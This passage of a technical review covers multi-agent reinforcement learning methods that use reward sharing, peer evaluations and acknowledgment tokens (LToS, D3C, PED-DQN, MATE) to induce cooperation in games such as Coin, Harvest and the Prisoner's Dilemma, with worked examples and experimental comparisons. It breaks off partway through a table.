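That argument overlooks effects that travel further. Suppose the agents in the line keep 90%, 80% and 80% of their rewards, agent 2 splits the rest of its reward evenly, and nobody helps. If agent 1 raises its gift from 10% to 30%, helping becomes worth −0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.2 to agent 2, which starts to help. The total rises from 0 to 3. Half of the gain goes to agent 3, which isn't agent 1's neighbour, so agent 1's high-level policy counts only the other half. (Agent 1's own shaped reward rises to 1.3, so in this case even a selfish agent would give.)

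The best fractions also depend on what the low-level policies would learn under them, and retraining those policies for every candidate would take too long. Yi and colleagues approximate the retrained policies by the current ones after a single learning step. The gradient of the group's return then has two parts. The first is the effect of new fractions on the return with the updated policies held fixed. The second is the effect of the fractions on the learning step, which involves second derivatives and is the kind of effect LIO relies on. They drop the second part to save computation, and update the two levels in turn.

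Moving reward between agents can't change the total unless some agent acts differently. The remaining gradient is useful only because each low-level policy takes its row of W as input, so new shares can change its actions immediately. Each agent calculates how its value estimate would change with the shares it receives, and sends these derivatives to the neighbours that set those shares.

In a one-round game with everyone's actions held fixed, the derivative with respect to a share in agent 1's reward is agent 1's reward, whoever holds the share. These equal derivatives cancel because the shares must sum to one. The agents can therefore learn to share only if their value estimates account for how the shares affect others' behaviour.

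### How LToS performed

The first experiment, Prisoner, puts two agents in a corridor with a goal worth 1 at each end and another in the middle. The middle goal is closer, but if both agents go for it, only one gets it, with equal chances. Independent Q-learners both went for the middle goal and averaged about 0.5 each. LToS quickly reached the best average return, as did a single controller for both agents and Coco-Q, a method for two-player games that includes reward transfers. QMIX and agents with fixed equal reward shares also eventually learned to cooperate. LIO cooperated early but not steadily.

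LToS reached cooperation with one agent at first giving all of its reward to the other. If the recipient also keeps its own reward, it receives the pair's total and so prefers that they reach two goals. The giver gets nothing whatever happens, so it has no reason to race for the middle. This works well for the group, but a selfish agent would be unlikely to volunteer for it.

In Jungle, 20 agents and 12 pieces of food share a 30 by 30 grid. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, but the victim loses 4. Each agent's neighbours are the three agents closest to it, so the graph changes as they move. In the third experiment, each agent controls the traffic lights at one junction, either in a simulated grid of 36 junctions or in a real layout of 33 from Shenzhen. The agent's reward is minus the length of the queues at its junction.

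The table shows the average reward per step in Jungle, where higher is better, and the average number of red lights a vehicle waits for per junction, where lower is better. DGN is LToS's low-level learner without reward sharing, and it uses neighbours' observations. In the version with fixed shares, agents keep a set fraction of their reward and divide the rest evenly. NeurComm, ConseNet and Intention Propagation let neighbours exchange information in other ways.

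| Method | Jungle | Traffic, 36 junctions | Traffic, Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|---|
| LToS | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Fixed shares | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| DGN | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Independent Q-learners (DQN) | 0.24 | 0.90 | 13.99 |
| Intention Propagation | 0.63 | 4.67 | 5.52 |
| NeurComm | −0.05 | 0.71 | 2.27 |
| ConseNet | −0.04 | 0.78 | 7.63 |
| QMIX | 0.04 | 5.94 | 19.74 |
| LIO | 0.00 | 7.74 | 19.15 |
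| Rough estimate of the best possible | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

LToS did best in all three settings, averaged over five runs. In Jungle, it stayed ahead of DGN and fixed sharing with anywhere from 10 to 50 agents. DGN's results show, though, that most of the improvement over independent learners in Jungle and Shenzhen came from seeing the neighbours' observations. Yi and colleagues write that fixed sharing did not improve on DGN in Jungle, but their figures show a small gain.

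Fixed shares may do little in Jungle because each neighbour's share is too small to deter attacks. With an own share of 0.5, LToS's starting value in this game, each of an agent's three neighbours gets a sixth of its reward. An agent that attacks a neighbour keeps half of the reward of 2 and bears a sixth of the victim's loss of 4, for a net gain of 0.33. The attack would be unprofitable if the attacker's share of the victim's reward were above a quarter. An agent able to vary its shares could therefore protect itself by giving a larger one to its most threatening neighbour. Yi and colleagues analyse the learned shares only in the traffic grid, so it isn't known whether the agents learned this in Jungle.

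In the traffic grid, most agents kept less of their own reward during the two rush periods. They kept the least in the second period, when vehicles arrived at twice the rate of the first. Junctions at the edge of the grid also settled on keeping quite different shares from those in the middle. The best share to keep evidently varies with time and place, so a single fixed value can't match it.

### The price of anarchy

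In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), agents also learn how to divide their rewards, but each agent adjusts its weights based on its own results. The paper uses losses, which agents try to minimise, instead of rewards.

One of their examples shows why they change the incentives rather than the learning rule. Each of two agents picks a number x between 0 and 1, and its loss is x² plus 1/(y² + 0.1), where y is the other's number. Both pick 0 and have a loss of 10 each, although they could have had 1.9 each. An agent that anticipates how the other learns, as in LOLA, still picks 0, because the other's number never affects which choice of its own is best. If each agent bore half of the pair's total loss, both would pick the number that gives them 1.9 each.

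The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses in this way. It is the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss, so it is 1 when even the worst equilibrium is as good as any outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with rewards −1, −3, 0 and −2, it is 4/2 = 2. The ratio depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every loss does not change the players' incentives but lowers the ratio to 6/4 = 1.5.

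Computing the price exactly requires finding both the worst equilibrium and the best outcome, which is rarely feasible, so game theorists often bound it using a condition called smoothness, which limits how much the players can harm each other. *The Shared Discovery Paradox* (2026), which attributes the measure to Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), gives an example in terms of rewards. N searchers choose boxes to search, and those who find the prize in the same box split it. The best total is at most 2 − 1/N times the total at the worst equilibrium. Because the game is smooth, the bound also covers the average play of no-regret learners, even if they never reach an equilibrium. These learners do about as well over time as they would have with any single fixed choice.

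### How D3C adjusts the weights

In D3C, each agent decides how to distribute its own loss, so it sets a column of W, as in LToS. Each agent starts by keeping 99% of its loss. All agents can share with one another, so each broadcasts its reward to the whole group.

Gemp and colleagues define a local price of anarchy that considers only the outcomes along the next learning step. They bound it by the largest of the agents' individual estimates, where agent i's estimate is

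ρᵢ = 1 + Δt · max(0, d/dt log fᵢ + ‖∇fᵢ‖² / (μ̄ fᵢ)).

Here fᵢ is agent i's loss after mixing, Δt is the size of the learning step, ∇fᵢ is the gradient with respect to agent i's own strategy, and μ̄ is a constant chosen by the user. When μ̄ is large, the last term disappears, and ρᵢ is the factor by which agent i's loss grows in one step, or 1 if the loss falls. If one step reduces agent 1's loss from 2 to 1.9 and raises agent 2's from 2 to 2.1, the bound is 1.05.

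Each agent changes its own fractions to reduce ρᵢ, with an optional penalty for moving away from keeping all of its own loss. It changes the fractions when its loss is rising and keeps them the same when its loss is falling. This resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When an agent passes some of its loss to another, the other agent has a reason to reduce that loss, so its next learning step becomes less harmful.

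To handle games with negative losses, Gemp and colleagues drop the logarithm and replace the last term with a constant, ε. If ε were 0, agents that had already settled on mutual defection would not change their fractions, because nobody's loss would be changing. The local bound would be 1, even though the true price of anarchy is 2.

In reinforcement learning, agents can't calculate these derivatives directly, so they experiment. An agent changes its fractions at random, keeps them for a number of training steps and compares its return with the previous trial's. With ε = 0, it moves away from the new fractions if the return fell and otherwise does nothing. But Gemp and colleagues list ε = 100 for Coin, Cleanup and a version of Harvest. With trials of 5 to 10 steps, that is far more than any plausible improvement per step. An agent then moves away from all the fractions it tries, only slightly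 less far after a good trial, so it doesn't "stay" when it wins. Over many trials the random directions average out and leave a drift towards better fractions.

### What D3C achieved

The clearest results come from games where the agents could use exact gradients. In one road network, four drivers each take 65 minutes when they split evenly between two routes. Adding a shortcut makes everybody worse off, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Each driver saves time by taking the shortcut, whatever the others do, but when all four take it, every trip lasts 80 minutes. Ordinary gradient learners reached this outcome, with a price of anarchy of 80/65, or about 1.23. D3C agents came close to the best total travel time, and also had shorter average trips in 1,000 randomly generated networks with the same paradox.

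In a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player sets a number for how far it cooperates with each opponent. Over 1,000 runs, D3C brought the price of anarchy down to 1, but the dilemma was mild, since the price started at only about 1.11. With n players and a game parameter c, Gemp and colleagues' loss function gives a total loss of n(n − 1)c² at the equilibrium and (n − 1)²c² at best, so the starting price is n/(n − 1) for every c. They instead give it as n/(c(n − 1)) and conclude that it grows without limit as c shrinks.

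The remaining experiments used reinforcement learning. In Trust-Your-Brother, a predator chases two agents around a table, and its target can escape only if the other agent moves out of the way. Both agents learned to weight the other's reward more heavily than their own, and they approached the maximum return. In Coin, two agents came close to the return of agents trained on the total reward. However, they alternated between cooperation and defection, and both became more selfish during the same periods. Gemp and colleagues found this synchrony unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018).

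In Cleanup with five agents, D3C raised both the total and the individual returns above those of selfish learners. Agents trained on the total return always split into three harvesters and two cleaners, and the cleaners collected nothing. D3C agents took turns, and all of them earned something. In the smaller version of Cleanup that Yang and colleagues used to test LIO, D3C came near the optimum, but so did ordinary selfish learners, contrary to Yang and colleagues' results. The game is therefore a poor test of D3C or LIO. In the Harvest variant, D3C improved on selfish learning only slowly.

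Because each agent reacts to its own mixed loss, D3C doesn't always lead to full sharing. In a simulated election with two candidates in each of two parties, every candidate ended up with about 46% of its own loss, 46% of its party colleague's and 4% of each opponent's. The candidates stopped attacking their own party but continued to compete with the other. In another game, minimizing the total loss requires one agent's loss to grow without limit so that the other can gain even more. D3C stopped at losses of about 1.08 and −1.16.

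### Whether D3C needs a collective aim

D3C partly avoids the assumption behind LToS, because no agent tries to raise the group's return. Each agent starts out almost entirely selfish and changes its fractions in response to its own loss after mixing. This mixed loss increasingly includes other agents' losses, so a change may lower it even though the agent's original loss has grown.

Gemp and colleagues also tried the purely selfish version, in which each agent adjusts its fractions to reduce its original loss. It worked in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma but failed to minimise the price of anarchy with 3, 5 or 10 players. They don't explain why, but the line graph suggests that an agent that stops giving soon loses the other's cooperation when there are only two agents, whereas with three it can rely on somebody else's gift.

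D3C agents also don't need anyone's consent to share, and whether sharing benefits the giver or the recipient at first depends on the sign of the rewards. An agent with a loss of 2 that hands over 10% of it is immediately better off by 0.2, and the recipient takes on that loss. When rewards are positive, as they mostly are in Cleanup, giving immediately leaves the giver worse off. Gemp and colleagues describe passing on losses as stealing and note that the recipient can't refuse. They suggest a negotiation phase as the missing step towards a market. They also tested a scheme in which agents choose whose losses to take on, but it made no significant progress in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

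The paper's case that individuals would want to take part relied partly on a penalty for moving away from selfishness, but the penalty was zero in every experiment except Coin, where it was tiny. The stronger evidence is that agents in symmetric games ended up better off individually. This shows that everyone gains if everyone takes part, which is true of cooperation in any symmetric social dilemma. It doesn't show whether an agent gains by taking part when the others already do, which is the harder question.

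Gemp and colleagues prove that, in one game, agents can benefit from using D3C even when another player stays selfish. In their many-player Prisoner's Dilemma with c = 1, three selfish players lose 2 each. If two of them use D3C and the third stays selfish, the two lose 1.5 each and the selfish player loses 2.5. But players in this game choose separately how to treat each opponent, so the two can cooperate with each other and defect against the outsider. In Harvest or Cleanup, agents can't easily keep an outsider away from the apples, so the result doesn't carry over. With D3C, agents can thus arrive at shared incentives through individual learning rules, provided that all of them follow the rule.

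### Weights in later work

Most recent methods either learn something other than the fractions or set them from outside. In *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and Xuan (2025) reported better results than all their baselines, including LToS, in traffic networks with up to 167 junctions. Their agents learn which neighbours to listen to, but weight a neighbour's reward by a fixed discount for distance. They add this reward to their own, so the total isn't preserved.

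*Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) comes closer to learned shares. Its agents weight their neighbours by position in the network, for example by favouring the nearest ones or those that form a critical connection. In Harvest, population-based training tunes these weights during learning. It runs several versions in parallel and keeps adjusting the settings of the better ones. The tuning aims to increase the collective return, as in LToS, but an outside procedure does it instead of the agents.

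A single fixed ratio remains the simplest alternative, though the ratio needed differs between games. Guo and colleagues looked for the smallest exchange ratio that achieved at least 95% of the best return in each of their games. Every game needed some exchange, but a ratio of 0.25 was enough in Coop Mining.

Two other methods let agents respond to how their neighbours behave. In one, from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, an agent estimates what would have happened if a co-player had acted differently, and gives the co-player reward only if the actual action was better than this baseline. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents came to cooperate about 93% of the time. The designers chose the sharing rule, so the agents don't learn whether sharing reward benefits them.

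In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent plays social dilemmas with its four neighbours and then rates them. The ratings change the neighbours' rewards, and each agent learns how to rate by considering how its ratings affect its own objectives. This makes its objective closer to a selfish one than the objective in LToS. But an agent sends its neighbours a rating rather than a fraction of its own reward, so the method does not show whether a selfish agent would learn to give reward away.

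## Acknowledgment tokens: the two-phase protocol

An agent that shares its reward has to decide how much to give away and to whom, but an agent that sends acknowledgment tokens does not. After each step, it checks whether its situation has improved or worsened and sends its neighbours a number that depends on the result. The neighbours add this number to their own rewards. Sending it doesn't reduce the sender's reward, and the sender follows a fixed rule about when to send, so the agents only have to learn how to act in the environment.

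### PED-DQN: evaluations from peers

Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, described a forerunner called PED-DQN (Peer Evaluation-based Dual DQN). They had in mind agents that have separate rewards but are willing to cooperate if they get a suitable incentive. After each step, agent k works out

zₖ = rₖ + γ · Qₖ(new observation, next action) − Qₖ(old observation, action taken),

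where Qₖ is its estimate of the future reward that follows an action and γ is the discount factor. The reward plus the new estimate is what the step turned out to be worth, and the old estimate is what the agent expected. The difference is called the temporal-difference error. It is positive if the step went better than expected and negative if it went worse. Reinforcement learners normally use this error to correct their own predictions. In PED-DQN, each agent also sends it to its peers, the agents whose behaviour affects what it observes.

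The recipient averages the evaluations it gets and keeps a running average Z for each combination of observation and action. It then learns from r + βZ, where r is its own reward and β is the weight on its peers' evaluations. With β = 0 it is an independent learner.

Hostallero and colleagues tried this in a Prisoner's Dilemma where two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The table shows how agent 1's rewards changed over training:

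| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3 → 3.11 | 0 → 0.10 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 4 → 1.11 | 1 → −1.90 |

A defection by agent 1 lowers agent 2's reward by 3. By the end of training agent 2 expected cooperation, so a defection produced an evaluation of about −3, which agent 1 added to its own reward. Cooperating became better than defecting by 2 in both columns, which is the pair's net loss from a defection (3 lost and 1 gained). Sharing rewards has a similar effect, but here agent 1 receives only the part of agent 2's reward that agent 2 didn't expect. When rewards are as expected, the evaluations are close to zero and add little noise.

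Each agent has two networks. One learns from the environment reward and produces the evaluations, and the other learns from the reshaped reward and picks the actions. The separation matters because an agent with a single network would evaluate its peers based partly on the evaluations it had received. In a test where predators could either hunt together or save their energy, agents with a single network saved their energy even though hunting earned a higher reward. Hostallero and colleagues suspect that the agents kept passing on poor evaluations from early in training.

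In the other main test, eight agents in a ring passed gems to their neighbours, and each transfer gave both the sender and the receiver a penalty of 1. Independent learners that already had the gems they needed stopped passing any on, even when agents further along were still short. PED-DQN clearly outperformed independent learners and QMIX. When agents sent their immediate rewards instead of evaluations, results got worse after the first quarter of training, because an immediate reward includes the penalty for a transfer but not its later benefit.

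The method does not guarantee that learning will converge. Its messages are exact numbers that reveal something about how the sender values its situation, and the recipient cannot reply to them.

### The two tests in MATE

*Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2022) proposed MATE (Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange), a protocol in which every message has the same size and every recipient answers. An agent decides what to send by testing for monotonic improvement, meaning it checks whether its situation is at least as good as it expected. The test has two versions.

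The reward-average version compares the latest reward with the average of the agent's rewards so far:

MI(r) = r − r̄.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, which applies MATE to quantum learning agents, takes this average over the current episode. The other version uses the temporal-difference error:

MI(r) = r + γV(new history) − V(old history),

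where V is the agent's estimate of its future reward given what it has seen. Suppose an agent expects a future reward of 10, gets nothing at this step and moves to a place from which it expects 11. With γ = 0.95, the error is 0 + 10.45 − 10 = 0.45, so its situation has improved. If its average reward so far were 0.2, the reward-average test would give −0.2 for the same step.

An agent passes either test if the result is zero or more. Phan and colleagues count zero as an improvement so that agents keep encouraging behaviour that works. Both tests use only the agent's own information, so no agent needs to learn another's goals or actions.

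### Requests and responses

All tokens have the same value x, which the experimenter sets in advance. After the agents have acted and received their environment rewards, they exchange tokens in two phases:

1. **Request.** Each agent tests its environment reward. If it passes, it sends x to every neighbour, which Phan and colleagues compare to thanking them.
2. **Response.** Each agent that receives a request adds x to its own environment reward and repeats the test. If it passes, it sends back +x. If it fails, the token wasn't enough to make up for what happened to it, and it sends back −x.

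Agent i's shaped reward is then

r′ᵢ = rᵢ + max(requests received) + min(responses received),

where a term is 0 if no such token arrived. The shaped reward therefore lies between rᵢ − x and rᵢ + 2x. An agent that sends no request gets no response, so it cannot be rejected.

Under this formula, an agent gains x when all its neighbours accept. The 2022 pseudocode instead starts the response term at 0 and then takes the minimum, so only rejections affect it.

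### A step of Coin with x = 1

The game of Coin shows what the tokens change. Suppose there are two agents and x = 1, and the value estimates are flat, so that they cancel and the temporal-difference error is simply the reward. Agent 1 can take its own coin, do nothing, or take agent 2's coin:

| Agent 1's choice | Environment rewards | Who sends a request | Responses | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
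| Takes its own coin | 1, 0 | Both | Both accept | 3, 2 |
| Does nothing | 0, 0 | Both | Both accept | 2, 2 |
| Takes agent 2's coin | 1, −2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 rejects | 0, −1 |

If agent 1 takes agent 2's coin, agent 2 has lost 2, so it sends no request. It gets a token worth 1 from agent 1, but −2 + 1 is still negative, so it rejects the request. Agent 1 ends up with 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

An independent learner gets 1 for a coin of either colour. With tokens, agent 1 gets 3 for its own coin, 2 for waiting and 0 for taking agent 2's coin. Under the pseudocode it would get 2, 1 and 0, so the order is the same but the penalty is smaller. The result also depends on the size of the token, because agent 2 would have accepted a token of 2.

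Value estimates change as agents learn, which complicates the example. An agent trains its estimates on shaped rewards but uses its environment reward to test whether to send a request. If both agents got a shaped reward of 2 at every step, each would come to expect a total of 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. A step in which nothing happened would then score 0 + 0.95 × 40 − 40 = −2 and fail the test. Even an agent that took the other's coin would score 1 − 2 = −1, send no request and avoid the rejection.

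Taken literally, the equations would make agents stop thanking each other for ordinary steps once they had come to expect thanks, and start again after their expectations had fallen. Phan and colleagues don't discuss this. The agents in their experiments still learned to cooperate, but the table describes an agent early in training better than one that has been getting tokens for a long time.

### Why a maximum and a minimum

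With one neighbour, taking the maximum or minimum of the tokens makes no difference. With several, an agent could add up the tokens instead, but Phan and colleagues reject this because a satisfied majority could outweigh one neighbour that has been harmed. In Coin with four agents, for example, an agent that takes another's coin gets one rejection and two acceptances, which add up to +1 but have a minimum of −1. Phan and colleagues worry that such isolated dissatisfaction would spread and eventually undermine cooperation.

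A learner, however, compares what it gets for one action with what it would have got for another. With four agents, x = 1 and flat value estimates, the shaped rewards are:

| The agent's choice | Maximum and minimum | Sums |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its own coin | 3 | 7 |
| Does nothing | 2 | 6 |
| Takes another agent's coin | 1 | 4 |

Taking another agent's coin is worse than doing nothing by 2 with sums and by only 1 with the maximum and minimum that MATE uses. The victim stops sending requests in both cases, but the maximum does not change as long as another neighbour still sends one. So in this example MATE's formula deters theft less than sums would.

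The minimum also helps when an agent harms one neighbour but pleases two others that would otherwise have rejected its request. With sums, the agent could still gain, but with the minimum it gains nothing unless every neighbour that answers accepts.

Taking the maximum and minimum also limits how much reward the tokens can add. With twelve agents and x = 1, summing the tokens instead could give an agent up to 22 per step, far more than the 1 it gets for an apple. In MATE the limit is 2. Phan and colleagues see this as protection against agents that idle and rely on tokens for reward.

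### Experiments without disturbances

Phan and colleagues tested both versions of MATE with x = 1, averaging 20 runs for each method. Every agent was an independent actor-critic learner with small networks, and training lasted 5,000 epochs of 10 episodes each. In Coin, all agents were neighbours. In Harvest, an agent's neighbours were those inside its 7-by-7-cell field of view, and every agent received a penalty of 0.01 at each step to add some pressure.

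Phan and colleagues compared MATE with naive learning, LIO, both variants of gifting and an agent that moves at random. They also compared it with LOLA in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two-agent Coin. They took LOLA's figures, and LIO's for the Prisoner's Dilemma, from the original papers, so these comparisons are looser than the others. They chose the shared training settings to suit LIO and naive learning, so the settings didn't favour MATE.

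| Game | MATE, temporal-difference test | MATE, reward-average test | LIO | Gifting and naive learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defect |
| Coin, 2 agents | Highest total | Above random | Second | About the same as random |
| Coin, 4 agents | Highest total | Below random | Second | Below random |
| Harvest, 6 agents | Similar to LIO, gifting and naive learning | – | Similar | Similar |
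| Harvest, 12 agents | Highest total, stays stable | Lowest total of the learners | Improves, then declines | Improve, then decline |

In two-agent Coin, LIO's total reward first rose above LOLA's and then fell to about the same level, although LOLA agents more often took coins of their own colour. Phan and colleagues conclude that one LIO agent collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for staying away. The total reward doesn't show this arrangement, so the own-coin rate is a useful check. MATE with the temporal-difference test had the highest own-coin rate with both two and four agents.

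With six agents in Harvest, the methods were nearly equal in efficiency, equality and sustainability, and MATE was only slightly more peaceful. Even naive learners managed the apples well, so the tokens could improve little. With twelve agents on the same map, the initial number of apples was the same but competition was much stronger. All the baselines improved at first and later became more aggressive, while MATE kept its efficiency, equality and sustainability stable. MATE's advantage therefore appears where selfish learning fails.

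In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 20 new runs of 4,000 epochs each. MATE again did much better than LIO in both versions of Coin and in Harvest with twelve agents. Their new protocol, DRIVE, did about as well as MATE, slightly better in Coin with four agents and slightly worse in Harvest. The study confirms that the result holds up in new runs, but it isn't an independent replication because some of MATE's inventors took part.

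These experiments show that MATE beats several other incentive schemes. None of the experiments included agents that shared all their rewards equally, so they don't show whether tokens do better than equal sharing.

### Why the reward-average test failed

With the reward-average test, agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma ended up defecting, just as they did without tokens. Phan and colleagues attribute the test's poor results in Coin to its short-sightedness. Most steps in Coin give no reward, and a reward of 0 doesn't show whether the agent is about to reach a coin. The temporal-difference test does show this if the agent has explored enough to have good value estimates.

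The failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma may occur because the test compares an agent only with its own past. Each reward is as good as the one before whether both agents always defect or both always cooperate. The test doesn't distinguish these two situations, so it gives the agents no lasting reason to prefer cooperation. Delayed rewards can't explain the failure, because every round gives an immediate reward.

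Altmann and colleagues describe the effect of MATE on the Prisoner's Dilemma with a table that avoids this problem. With x = 1 and the rewards −1, −3, 0 and −2, it gives agent 1:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 1 | −2 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | −1 | −2 |

Cooperating gives an agent 2 more reward than defecting if the other agent cooperates, and the same reward if the other defects. But the table assumes that two cooperators exchange tokens and two defectors don't, which the protocol doesn't ensure. If two defectors did exchange tokens, each would get −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 and would do worse by switching to cooperation, so mutual defection would still be an equilibrium.

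The temporal-difference test has an advantage because the agents observe the previous round. If they have learned that a round of mutual defection leads to more defection, they expect less reward after it. A round that takes them from cooperation to defection then fails the test, even if its reward looks normal. This would explain why the agents cooperated only in this version, but Phan and colleagues didn't record which rounds produced tokens.

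### One agent that deviates

Phan and colleagues then replaced one agent with a deviator that avoided being penalised, in one of three ways:

- In *Complete*, the agent ignores the protocol and learns from its environment reward alone.
- In *Request*, the agent sends no requests, so nobody can reject it. It still answers the others and keeps the tokens they send.
- In *Response*, the agent sends requests and answers the others, but leaves the responses it gets out of its reward.

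In Harvest with twelve agents, one deviator of any kind made no difference. In Coin with four agents, each kind lowered the total, though the group still did better than naive learners and took more coins of the right colour. A Complete deviator did the most damage. With a Response deviator, the group did slightly better than LIO. With a Request deviator, the group's total was below LIO's, but its own-coin rate was higher.

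A Complete deviator is worst, probably because it never rejects a request. An agent that takes one of the deviator's coins therefore gets a shaped reward of 3, the same as for taking a coin of its own. The others can't target the deviator's coins because they can only tell whether a coin is their own. But one in three coins of the wrong colour belongs to the deviator, so taking a wrong-coloured coin gives (1 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.67 on average, compared with 2 for doing nothing. A single Complete deviator shrinks the other agents' incentive to leave coins alone from 1 to 0.33. Request and Response deviators still reject requests when someone harms them, so the full incentive remains.

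None of the three kinds of deviator has a reason to pay attention to a coin's colour. In Coin with four agents, a Request or Response deviator gets a reward of 2 for any coin, because the agents it hasn't harmed keep sending it tokens. A Complete deviator gets 1. The deviator probably collects more environment reward than the others, who mostly leave its coins alone while it takes theirs. Phan and colleagues report results only for the whole group, so their tests show that cooperation survives one deviator but not whether the deviator benefits. If it does, an agent's owner has a reason to switch the protocol off, and the experiments don't include groups with several deviators.

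A dishonest agent could do more harm than any of these deviators. Suppose one of the four agents in Coin rejects every request. The minimum is then always −1 for an agent that sends a request, so each of the others gets 1 for its own coin, 0 for doing nothing and 1 for someone else's coin. The tokens no longer penalise theft, so one agent has restored the original game for everyone. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that DRIVE, which also uses minimums, is similarly vulnerable to false responses.

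### Lost messages

To simulate an unreliable network, Phan and colleagues let each step of an exchange (sending the request, receiving it, sending the response and receiving it) fail with probability δ. They compared final results for δ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8.

In Coin with four agents, MATE started to lose performance at a failure rate of δ = 0.1, but its average total never fell below zero, and at least half of the coins its agents took were their own at every failure rate. For LIO, the share of own coins was between 0.3 and 0.4, and at δ = 0.8 its total dropped below that of random agents. In Harvest with twelve agents, MATE was hardly affected up to δ = 0.4. At δ = 0.8 it got much worse, and its equality fell below that of random agents, but it still beat the other methods on every other measure.

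Phan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two games to the range of communication. In Harvest, agents exchange tokens only with nearby agents, so a failure stays local, whereas in Coin one can affect the whole group.

The results at high failure rates are surprisingly good. If all four parts of an exchange fail independently, an agent gets an answer to its request with probability (1 − δ)⁴:

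| Failure rate δ | Chance that a request gets an answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 13% |
| 0.8 | 0.16% |

At δ = 0.8, when an agent takes another agent's coin, the victim's rejection reaches it only about once in 600 times. The agents should then behave almost like naive learners, who take their own coin about a quarter of the time, but they did so at least half the time. The paper does not explain this difference. Either rare tokens influence learning more than this calculation suggests, or the failures in the simulation worked differently from the description. Until someone resolves this, the results for moderate failure rates are the safer evidence of robustness.

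### The comparison with tit-for-tat

Phan and colleagues present MATE as a relative of tit-for-tat. They list four qualities that made that strategy successful in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and argue that MATE has all of them:

| Quality | Tit-for-tat | MATE |
|---|---|---|
| Niceness | Never defects first | Opens each exchange with a positive token |
| Retaliation | Defects after the other defects | Rejects requests when it is worse off |
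| Forgiveness | Cooperates again once the other does | Keeps no record of past rejections |
| Clarity | Easy to recognise | Uses a short, fixed protocol |

They also point out that tit-for-tat needs to see the other player's actions and know which of them count as cooperation. In Harvest, no single move is clearly cooperative, and agents see only part of the map. MATE can run there because it needs neither kind of knowledge. An agent only has to notice whether it is worse off.

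MATE is less like tit-for-tat in how it retaliates. Tit-for-tat defects in the game itself, which lowers the other player's actual reward, so even an opponent that cares only about that reward has a reason to cooperate. A rejection in MATE only lowers a number that the other agent is supposed to add to its own reward. A Complete or Response deviator leaves that number out and loses nothing, so rejections deter only agents that include it.

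The protocol also does not tell an agent how to act. An agent that uses MATE can be the first to take someone else's coin, so it is nice only in how it uses tokens. If it plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a partner that sends no tokens, it receives only its environment reward and gradually learns to defect. This eventually protects it from exploitation, but more slowly than tit-for-tat, which would respond in the next round.

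Retaliation in MATE can also hit the wrong agents. If agent 1 takes agent 2's coin in the four-agent game, agent 2 rejects every request it gets, including those from agents 3 and 4, who had no part in it. With flat value estimates and x = 1, agent 1 ends the step with 1, and agents 3 and 4 end it with 0 instead of the 2 they would have got in a quiet step. Agents 3 and 4 couldn't have prevented this, so over many steps it should add noise to their learning without biasing it. But the noise grows with the number of neighbours that others might harm, a problem two-player tit-for-tat doesn't have.

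Phan and colleagues take the deviation tests as support for the comparison. The group did better with the Response deviator, which still sends requests, than with the Request deviator, which doesn't. Phan and colleagues attribute this difference to niceness. The Complete deviator, which lacks niceness, retaliation and forgiveness, did worst. This order fits their account, but the deviators differ in several ways at once. Isolating forgiveness, for example, would require an agent that follows the protocol but rejects requests for some time after it has been harmed.

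## How large a token should be

The main experiments with MATE used tokens worth 1, the same as a coin or an apple. Phan and colleagues also tried other sizes, and later protocols let the agents work out the size themselves. Tokens that are too small can't outweigh what an agent gains by harming another, and tokens that are too large also fail, though the reasons are less clear.

### The thresholds in Coin

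Suppose two agents play Coin with flat value estimates, and one of them can either take the other's coin or do nothing. If it does nothing, it gets 2x, because the other agent sends it a request and also accepts its own. If it takes the coin, it earns 1 but gets no request, since the other agent has just lost 2. The victim's response depends on the size of the token:

- If x is below 2, the token doesn't make up for the loss, and the victim rejects it. The thief gets 1 − x, so theft changes its reward by 1 − 3x compared with doing nothing.
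- If x is 2 or more, the victim accepts. The thief gets 1 + x, so theft changes its reward by 1 − x.

Theft therefore pays only when x is below 1/3. Under the 2022 pseudocode, where an accepted request earns nothing, the threshold would be 1/2.

In their paper on DRIVE, Altmann and colleagues derive a similar condition for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tokens make cooperation worthwhile when

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3).

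The second term arises in the same way as the 1/3 in Coin. A defector gains T − R against a cooperator, but it misses out on two tokens it would have received and loses a third token through the rejection. The first term compensates a lone cooperator for its loss, assuming that two defectors exchange no tokens. With R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, x must be at least 1.

With four agents in Coin, the two bystanders keep sending requests to the thief, so it loses less by stealing. The table shows how much more an agent gets for taking another's coin than for doing nothing:

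| Token value x | Two agents | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
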